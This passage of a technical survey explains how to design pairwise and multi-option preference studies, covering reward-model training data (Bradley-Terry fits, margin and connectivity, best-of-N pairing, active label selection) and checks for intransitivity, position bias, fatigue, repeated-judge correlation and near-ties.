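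In one study, 960 people each compared the final choice with the model's default answer. Some followed their own taste and others played an assigned character. The table gives the percentage who preferred the final choice, alongside the result for a method that fits the same kind of weights to comparisons of random pairs.

| Task | Own taste, random pairs | Own taste, UserAlign | Character, random pairs | Character, UserAlign |
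|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food advice, 5 comparisons | 73 | 79 | 72 | 83 |
| Food advice, 10 comparisons | 77 | 86 | 78 | 89 |
| Images, 10 comparisons | 78 | 80 | 76 | 82 |
| Images, 20 comparisons | 79 | 82 | 82 | 90 |

A candidate chosen at random beat the default 42% to 47% of the time, so even five questions helped a lot. The advantage of choosing the questions carefully is less certain. The standard errors are three to four points, so the differences for images judged by people's own taste, the condition closest to real use, could easily be due to chance.

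UserAlign also treats every answer as free of noise. If each answer were right 84% of the time, all ten would be right in only 17% of sessions, and one mistake can rule out the user's true favourite. A single user is probably more consistent than that, because agreement between annotators also reflects differences in taste. Pădurean and colleagues have a version that allows for noise and guarantees a nearly best answer, but it needs many more comparisons. The short version has no such guarantee, and the study tested only whether its choice beat the default.

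### Why reward-model data gets by with one label per pair

In Anthropic's HH dataset of helpful and harmless answers, each pair has a single fixed label. If annotators are right 84% of the time, about one label in six favours the worse answer. Wald's test can decide a pair with 99% confidence by collecting labels until one answer leads by three, which takes 4.4 labels on average. Deciding 10,000 pairs this way would take about 44,000 labels.

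A reward model doesn't need each of those decisions to be right, because errors on different prompts partly cancel when all the labels determine the same weights. How well they cancel depends on which pairs the annotators compared. For a reward that is a weighted sum of h features, Zhu, Jiao and Jordan (2023) bounded the error of the maximum-likelihood weights, a result that Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, use to design questions. Let z_i be the difference between the two answers' features in comparison i, and let Σ be the average of z_i z_iᵀ over all n comparisons. For a new pair with feature difference z, the error in the predicted score difference is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of the order of

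√((h + log(1/δ))/n) · √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z).

The part with n means that halving the error takes four times as many labels. The part with Σ measures how well the training comparisons cover the way the new pair differs. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 training pairs differ only in tone and the other 100 differ only in factual accuracy, by the same amount. The bound is then about ten times as high for a new pair that differs in accuracy as for one that differs in tone. If no training pair differs in accuracy, there is no bound for a new pair that does, just as the information rate is zero for a schedule that never shows one of the options.

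The formula also shows why labeling new pairs is usually a better use of the budget than relabeling old ones. Four labels on one pair add four copies of the same z_i z_iᵀ to the total, whereas labels on four different pairs can cover up to four different directions. Repeating a pair makes more sense when answers are expensive to generate or when the team needs to measure agreement.

The bound is too loose to be much use for calculating sample sizes. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for several models with seven billion parameters. With 10,000 comparisons, the first square root is then 0.64, before multiplying by a constant that grows quickly with the range of the scores. For comparison, an 84–16 preference corresponds to a score difference of only 1.65. In practice, reward models trained on 10,000 pairs predict preferences far better than chance, presumably because a much smaller number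 of feature combinations accounts for most of the variation in preferences.

### Margin and connectivity

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) extends this analysis to reward models of any form, including neural networks, and traces their accuracy to two properties of the data.

The *margin* of a pair is the difference between the two answers' true scores. A pair with a large margin stays in the right order even if the estimated scores are somewhat off.

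*Connectivity* measures how well the training comparisons can reveal the errors that matter when the reward model is used. It is based on a ratio defined for any two candidate reward models: the average squared difference between their predicted margins on the training pairs, divided by the same average on the test pairs, which represent the pairs on which the model will be used. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio over all pairs of candidates. It is low if two candidates can agree on nearly all the training pairs and still disagree on the test pairs. Like the information rate, it depends on the alternative that is hardest to distinguish from the truth using the data. For a reward model that is a weighted sum of features, connectivity reduces to the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix that plays the same role as Σ.

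Let λ be the connectivity and C a term that grows with the flexibility of the reward model and shrinks as labels accumulate. The share of test pairs that the model orders correctly is then at least

(share of test pairs with margin k or more) − constant × C/(k²λ),

for any k above zero. Small k includes more pairs in the first term but makes the second term larger, because narrow margins leave less room for error.

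Pukdee and colleagues tested both parts on artificial data with 16 items. Spacing the true scores evenly without changing their order widened the narrowest margins and raised accuracy substantially for small samples, but little for large ones. Making the rejected answers extremely easy or extremely hard to beat lowered both connectivity and accuracy. High connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy, as expected of a worst-case measure. Choosing the rejected answers to raise connectivity helped only when margins were already wide enough.

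They also trained four reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset, and tested them on pairs from UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity, × 10⁻⁴ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the narrowest margins but gives higher accuracy than both HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, whose comparisons emphasise safety and cover the test pairs poorly. UltraFeedback combines good coverage with the widest margins. HH-RLHF is an exception to the pattern, with nearly four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF but slightly lower accuracy. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of coverage and margins from those of other differences between the datasets, and the test labels came from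 another reward model, not people. Still, a gain of eight points at the same number of labels is a good reason to check coverage before buying more data. A team can compute connectivity from the feature differences in its own data.

### What Bradley-Terry training recovers

All of this assumes that some set of scores can reproduce people's preferences. When none can, Pukdee and colleagues show that training converges to the Bradley-Terry model with the smallest average KL divergence from the true preferences. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so the result depends on which pairs the team chose to compare.

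Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. If the data contains eight times as many comparisons of A with B as of either other pair, the fit predicts that 66% prefer A to B, close to the true 70%. But it also predicts that 58% prefer A to C, when only 30% do. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions won't correct this error.

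After 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted preference probabilities was still 6.6 percentage points in an artificial population that didn't fit the model, compared with 2.8 points in a matching population that did.

If the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt are drawn independently of each other, Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce the preferences in the data exactly. An answer's score is then the logarithm of how often it appears as the preferred answer divided by how often it appears as the rejected one. Data in which someone edited a bad answer to produce the good one clearly violates this condition, so the Bradley-Terry model may fit it badly.

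### Pairing the best of several answers with another

Many developers generate N answers to a prompt, have a person or a model pick the best, and pair that answer with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that raising N widens margins but lowers connectivity.

The analysis is simplest when the rejected answer is a separate random draw. Let F be the share of the model's answers that are no better than a given answer. When no single answer is very common, training recovers a reward of approximately (N − 1) log F plus a constant. This reward keeps the answers in their true order but stretches the distances between them. The difference in reward between an answer at the 90th percentile and one at the median is 0.59 for N = 2 and 8.8 for N = 16.

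The drawback is that nearly all the preferred answers come from the top. The better answer is below the median in one pair out of four with N = 2, and in one pair out of 65,536 with N = 16. Weak answers then appear almost only as losers to strong ones, which provides little evidence about how the weak answers rank against one another. Connectivity can shrink exponentially as N increases, while margins grow in proportion to N.

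Larger N should therefore help most when labels are scarce. Pukdee and colleagues tested this with UltraFeedback prompts, answers from Llama 3.1 8B, and a separate reward model as the judge. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2. In their artificial data, where the test covered all pairs evenly, N = 2 did at least as well as larger values with 8,192 or more training pairs. At 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to ten points better than N = 8.

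The saving of three quarters in the UltraFeedback test counts a pick from 16 answers as one label, so N = 16 saves effort only if such a pick takes less effort than four pairwise comparisons. If annotators can only compare pairs, finding the best of 16 takes 15 comparisons, and the 2,048 pairs would take 30,720 comparisons instead of 8,192. The paper gives log₂ N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout. N = 16 also needs twice as many generated answers, 32,768 instead of 16,384.

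Noise in human choices makes the comparison even less favourable, because the judge in the experiment always picked the answer it had scored highest. If people picked the better answer 84% of the time in every match, the best of 16 answers would win a four-round knockout only about half the time. A small N is safer for long answers and human annotators.

A team can also change which answers it generates. The margin between two answers grows faster with N when more of the generated answers fall between them in quality. In a test on safety data with N = 4, including more low-scoring answers improved accuracy, while including more high-scoring ones substantially reduced it. The test pairs consisted of a harmful answer and an acceptable one, so mediocre answers fell between them.

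### Choosing which comparisons to label

A team that already has many unlabelled pairs can use the labels collected so far to choose which to label next. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) studies this problem for a fixed collection of prompts with two answers each. The goal is to find weights that, with probability at least 1 − δ, correctly predict the majority's preference on every pair.

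Their lower bound has the same form as the one for I*, but the rivals are now all the weights that reverse at least one preference. Because the pairs share weights, reversing one preference usually changes the predictions for other pairs, so labels on those pairs are evidence too. The team may therefore need far fewer labels than if it had to decide each pair separately.

To approach the bound, Zhao and Jun divide the labels so as to minimise the largest value of

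(variance of the estimated score difference)/(true score difference)²

over all pairs. The leading term of their guarantee is within a constant factor of the lower bound, apart from logarithmic factors, if no preference is too lopsided. The other terms are large. With ten features, 1,000 pairs and δ = 0.01, the formula for the warm-up stage alone calls for several million labels, even if no preference is clearer than 84–16. The theorem shows which pairs deserve labels, but it can't set a budget.

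They also propose a simple greedy rule that is more practical. The team computes a confidence interval for each pair's score difference and labels the pair whose interval would have to shrink the most to exclude zero. Suppose one pair has an estimated difference of 2.0 ± 1.5 and another has 0.3 ± 0.8. The greedy rule selects the second pair, whereas a rule based only on uncertainty would select the first, whose preferred answer is already clear.

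The greedy rule can need far fewer labels than a rule based only on uncertainty. Suppose each of 100 pairs depends on its own feature, and the score difference is 1 for 99 of them and 0.1 for the other. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the uncertainty rule needs 100/0.1² = 10,000 labels, because it keeps dividing them almost evenly among the pairs. The greedy rule needs 100 + 1/0.1² = 200.

On Anthropic's HH data, with features from a small Gemma model and batches of 50 labels, the greedy rule led to more accurate predictions of held-out preferences than five alternatives, averaged over 50 runs. Choosing the pairs with the smallest estimated differences improved accuracy slowly at first but later nearly matched the greedy rule. The stored data has only one label per pair, so the experiment couldn't test what happens when the rule selects a close pair again.

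The greedy rule uses most of its labels on near-ties, which makes sense if every pair counts equally. But a developer who mainly wants the language model to avoid bad answers may not care which of two almost equally good ones scores higher. Zhao and Jun leave open how accuracy on pairs affects the quality of the final language model, so it isn't clear how much labeling near-ties improves it.

When annotators can rank several answers at once, the team also has to choose which answers to put in each question. Thekumparampil and colleagues use a *D-optimal design*, which distributes the questions to minimise the volume of the region of plausible weights. They do this by maximising the determinant of a matrix built, like Σ, from the feature differences between the answers in each question. This is difficult because there can be so many possible questions. For example, there are about 17 trillion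 ways to choose ten answers out of a hundred. At each step, their algorithm, DopeWolfe, randomly samples some of the possible questions, for example 100,000, and shifts some of the design's weight to the most informative one. For questions with three answers out of a hundred, about 100 steps were usually enough and took under three minutes.

In simulations with 100 to 1,000 ranked questions, the resulting data gave more accurate rankings than data from random questions or questions chosen by clustering. On Nectar, a dataset with seven answers per prompt, the method reduced the number of questions needed by about a factor of ten. Rankings also improved as each question included more answers, even though the proven error bound grows with the fourth power of that number. The bound is therefore not a reason to limit the number of answers per question. However, the tests with real rankings used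 stored data without noise, and people may rank ten answers less carefully than three.

Zhao and Jun found that D-optimal selection did well early on HH and then improved more slowly, because it doesn't use earlier answers to choose later questions. This is no disadvantage for a team that has to send all its questions to annotators in one batch, and the team can compute the whole design before labelling starts.

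## Checking that the choices fit the assumptions

The failure probability δ covers only the risk of a wrong answer from an unlucky sample. The guarantees also assume that choices follow one ordering in every display set, that the separation factor p holds for sets of every size, that each choice is an independent draw, and that no two options are tied. When one of these assumptions fails, collecting more data can make the team more confident in a wrong answer.

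### When the favourite depends on the display

Disagreement between people is harmless by itself, as the ordinal attraction model shows. The guarantees fail when the population's ordering changes with the display. Suppose visitors fall into three groups:

- 40% prefer A to B and B to C;
- 35% prefer C to B and B to A;
- 25% prefer B to A and A to C.

| Display set | Picks for A | Picks for B | Picks for C |
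|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C} | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| {A, B} | 40% | 60% | |
| {B, C} | | 65% | 35% |
| {A, C} | 65% | | 35% |

B gets the fewest votes in the full set, so Nested Elimination tends to drop B and then return A, which beats C. But B beats both A and C in pairwise comparisons, so a pairwise procedure returns B.

If the team assumes p = 0.9 and sets δ to 1%, Nested Elimination uses a threshold of M = 55 and returns A at least 93% of the time. If δ is one in a million, M rises to 142 and the method returns A more than 99.9% of the time. A chain of pairwise Wald tests with the same p and δ = 1% returns B in all but about one study in a billion.

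No p below 1 fits this population, so δ doesn't describe how reliable either answer is. The two procedures suit different decisions. A will sell best if the retailer sells all three designs side by side, but B may be the better choice if it makes only one, because B is nobody's last choice and A is the last choice of 35% of visitors. The team should decide which situation it is planning for and, where possible, show people the set they will later choose from.

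Comparing the full-set leader with its rivals in pairs can detect the problem. Comparing A with B until one leads by nine choices takes about 43 comparisons on average and puts B ahead 97% of the time. The check has to include designs that did badly in the full set, since B came last there.

### When preferences form a cycle

Now suppose that 40% of visitors rank the designs A-B-C, 35% rank them B-C-A and 25% rank them C-A-B. A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40, so there is no Condorcet winner. If the team compares two designs and then compares the winner with the third, the design that enters last almost always wins, so the order of the tests in effect determines the result.

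The team has not yet compared the final winner with one of its rivals, and that comparison would reveal the cycle. With more designs, the team should compare the winner with every design it hasn't yet been tested against. If the winner clearly loses one of these comparisons, the team can report that there is no overall winner or apply a tie-breaking rule that it chose in advance. The choice of rule affects which design wins, because A gets the most picks from the full set but B has the highest average share in pairwise comparisons, at 55%.

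A reward model can't represent a cycle either. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, propose using the pairwise preferences directly. Their method starts from a reference model and repeatedly replaces the current answer x with a new answer y. The probability of moving to y is proportional to

(reference model's probability of y) × exp(U(x, y)),

where U(x, y) is larger the more people prefer y to x. Over many steps, the share of time spent on each answer settles down, and these shares become the probabilities with which the trained model should give each answer.

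For the cycle above, suppose U is the log-odds that people prefer y to x, and the reference model gives the three answers equally often. The shares then settle at 37% for A, 35% for B and 28% for C. If one set of scores can represent the preferences, the method gives the same result as ordinary reward-based training. Koriyama and Liang also prove that when the preferences are close to such a set of scores, the first two steps provide most of the correction for cycles. The method suits a language model, which can vary its answers, but it doesn't help a retailer who has to choose one bag to manufacture.

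### How other options change a choice

A larger display can add noise and also change people's preferences between two options. The simplest cause is similarity. Suppose 60% of visitors want a red bag and 40% want a blue one. If two nearly identical red bags appear with the blue one, the red bags might get 31% and 29% of the picks and the blue one 40%. The blue bag leads, although either red bag would beat it by 60 to 40 in a pair. Choosing the leader from the full set therefore gives the wrong answer. Nested Elimination usually recovers from this, because once it drops one red bag, that bag's supporters pick the other.

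*Nested logit* is a standard model of such groups of similar options. *Experimental Assortments for Choice Estimation and Nest Identification* (2026) proves that if two options always appear together, it is impossible to tell from the data whether they belong to the same group. Every pair of options therefore needs at least one display that includes only one of the two. Ten designs require at least four different display sets, because each design must appear in a different combination of sets and three sets allow only eight combinations.

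Two other effects are well known in marketing. In the *attraction effect* (as defined in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025), people choosing between A and B become more likely to choose A when a third option is added that is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B. In the *compromise effect*, adding an extreme option makes one of the original two look like a sensible middle choice. *DeepHalo* (2026) represents both effects by giving each option a basic utility and adding a term for each group of other options on display. Independence of irrelevant alternatives holds when all the added terms are zero.

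The damage such a term does depends on how close the contest is. Suppose a weak copy of A adds 0.3 to A's utility in a Plackett-Luce model, which multiplies A's odds against B by 1.35. If B normally beats A by 52 to 48, the ordering reverses, with A getting 55% of the picks that go to either of them. If B normally wins by 62.5 to 37.5, B stays ahead, but p has to rise from 0.6 to 0.81. Raising p can allow for a weaker lead but not for a reversal.

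### Position, inattention and fatigue

Some visitors click without looking. Suppose a fifth of visitors always click the first position, and the rest choose among ten designs according to the ordinal attraction model with p = 0.6. If the second-best design is always in the first position, it gets 39% of the picks and the best design gets 32%, so collecting more data only strengthens the evidence for the wrong design.

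If the team shuffles the positions for every visitor, the careless clicks spread evenly over the designs. The best design then gets 34% and the second-best 21%, so the ordering is right again. If the same share of visitors also click at random in smaller sets, the split in a pairwise comparison narrows from 62.5–37.5 to 60–40. Using 0.67 instead of 0.6 in the threshold restores the guarantee for the top option, and at δ = 1% it raises M only from 22 to 27. Random clicks affect the full ordering much more, because the tenth design now gets 91% as many picks as the ninth.

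Fatigue matters most when each annotator makes many choices. Procedures that drop options leave the closest contests until last, when annotators are tired and least reliable. Suppose the team stops comparing the final pair once one design leads by nine choices, expecting annotators to pick the better design 62.5% of the time. If fatigue lowers this to 55%, the probability of naming the wrong design rises from 1% to 14%. The team can avoid this by limiting the number of choices per person and bringing in new people for the last stage.

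Some answers may not reflect a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators may make up a preference on the spot, especially when the task is ambiguous or involves values. Standard choice models treat variation in answers as noise around a real preference, but the paper distinguishes two other cases, in which people have no underlying preference or their answers vary systematically with things like wording and position. Purely arbitrary answers push p towards 1, while answers that follow the wording can look like a strong preference. Rewording the question for some respondents helps to distinguish these cases.

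*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) uses a more direct test, secretly swapping an annotator's choice to see whether the annotator notices. It concludes that how developers ask for preferences may shape the answers in ways that current safeguards don't address.

### Whether larger displays are worth the time

The information a choice gives has to be weighed against the time it takes. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compared six interfaces in a study of 360 people, who gave feedback while an algorithm adjusted text summaries or the colours of photographs. People took longer to rank a list than to compare a pair, but the time per option didn't differ significantly. Ranking a list also didn't significantly improve the results of the optimisation, but an interface that let people show how far apart the ranked options were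 did better.

If time is proportional to the number of options viewed, the best mix of display sets still saves time in the hardest p-separable population. With ten designs, p = 0.6 and δ = 1%, the mix shows an average of 4.4 designs at a time, so people look at about 150 designs over 35 choices, compared with 526 for pairs. The saving disappears if larger displays make people so much less careful that the team has to use p = 0.76. The saving also depends on the weak designs being clearly weak.

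These calculations are about picking one favourite, but the participants in Ou and colleagues' study ranked or rated every option in a list. Picking a favourite may be quicker, so a team should time its own respondents.

Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of large display in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning judged video clips of a simulated hopping robot, spending 21 minutes with each of two interfaces. One showed pairs of clips, and the other let them compare two groups of clips. Participants recorded 86.7% more preferences with the group interface, and 10.8% of those preferences were wrong, compared with 12.8% for pairs. One participant said the group interface was more mentally demanding.

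These figures would imply about 2.2 times as much information per minute if the recorded preferences were independent. They aren't, because the software turns each judgement between groups of m and n clips into max(m, n) pairwise preferences, so one mistaken judgement can create several wrong preferences. If the team cautiously counts each judgement as one observation, the advantage disappears once judgements produce more than about 2.2 preferences on average.

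Kompatscher and colleagues' simulations also suggest that a preference from a group is less useful for training than one from a separate comparison. With the same number of recorded preferences, robots trained on groups chosen by an algorithm performed worse than robots trained on pairs. Groups chosen by a simulated user who could explore all the clips worked better than the algorithm's groups, so letting people decide what to compare may matter more than group size.

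### When the same judge repeats the same mistake

Wald's test assumes that asking again gives an independent answer. A person who remembers the question may repeat the first answer, and an AI judge with a fixed prompt and no randomness will always do so. Suppose such a judge gets 62.5% of pairs right. A test that stops at a lead of nine ends after nine identical answers, with a calculated error probability of 1% but an actual one of 37.5%. Nine identical answers are a warning sign because independent answers at this accuracy would all agree only 1.5% of the time.

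In *Noisy sorting without resampling*, Braverman and Mossel (2007) studied what a team can learn from only one answer per pair. They assumed that errors on different pairs are independent and that every answer is more likely to be right than wrong by some fixed margin. The team then can't recover the exact ordering of a long list, because only one noisy answer directly compares any two neighbours. But the ordering that contradicts the fewest answers is probably close to the true one. The total distance between options' estimated and true positions grows in proportion to K, and the largest single distance grows only like log K. An adaptive method can achieve this with on the order of K log K comparisons.

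Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, proved that no method can improve on these growth rates. If every comparison has error rate e, any method puts two options that are m places apart in the wrong order with probability at least

½ · (e/(1 − e))^(2m−1).

With e = 0.375, this is 30% for neighbours, 11% for options two places apart and 4% for options three places apart. The true limit for neighbours, including the top two options, is 37.5%, because both have the same chance of beating any third option, so only their direct comparison helps to order them. A team in this position can't name the top option with 99% confidence, however often it repeats its questions, but it can still separate strong options from weak ones.

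Geissmann and colleagues also give a fast sorting method for error rates below 25%. Braverman and Mossel's method works at any error rate below 50% but is far too slow for long lists. The team can find the best-fitting ordering of ten designs by integer programming.

Real judges are usually somewhere between independent and perfectly repetitive. Let b be the rate at which two different judges agree on a pair, and w the rate at which one judge agrees with their own earlier answer. The correlation between one judge's repeated answers is then

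ρ = (w − b)/(1 − b).

One judge's answers about a pair are worth at most 1/ρ answers from different judges, however many times the team asks. If b is 73% and w is 95%, ρ is 0.81 and the limit is about 1.2 answers. The team should use its budget to ask new judges rather than repeat questions to the same one.

New judges don't help with mistakes that everyone makes. If most annotators prefer longer answers whether or not they are better, the study will reliably measure that preference. Adding AI judges may not help either if their training gave them the same bias. To find such errors, the team needs some pairs whose right answers it knows from another source.

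### When two options are nearly tied

The number of choices grows like 1/(1 − p)² as p approaches 1. With ten designs and δ = 1%, the bound is about 26,000 choices to resolve a 50.5–49.5 split and about 650,000 for a 50.1–49.9 split. For an exact tie, the bound is infinite. In practice, the team sees the study run well past its planned length while the leading design keeps changing.

An even split between two designs can mean that everybody is indifferent or that two equal groups have strong and opposite tastes. Asking the same people again later helps distinguish these cases, because indifferent people often change their answers and people with strong tastes rarely do. The team can accept either design as nearly best if people are indifferent, but the retailer may do better to make both if they are divided.

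### Checks for a pilot

A pilot can test most of these assumptions before the team commits to a procedure:

- **Full set against pairs.** Show all the options to some people, then compare the leader with each rival in pairs. If it loses clearly, the team has to decide which kind of winner it wants.
- **Missing comparisons.** If a chain of pairwise tests produced the winner, test it against every option it hasn't met.
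- **Similar options.** Show each of two similar options without the other, and check whether the order of the leading options changes.
- **Position.** Shuffle the positions and count the picks for each one. With ten positions and 200 picks, more than about 32 for any position suggests a bias.
- **Repeated questions.** Ask some people the same question again after a delay, with the positions swapped, and calculate ρ.
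- **Fatigue.** Put a few easy pairs at the start and end of each session and compare the accuracy.
- **Time.** Record how long people take with each set size, and compare the total time of the possible schedules instead of the number of choices.
- **Near-ties.** If the two leaders are almost level, set the smallest difference worth resolving and a maximum number of choices before the main study begins.
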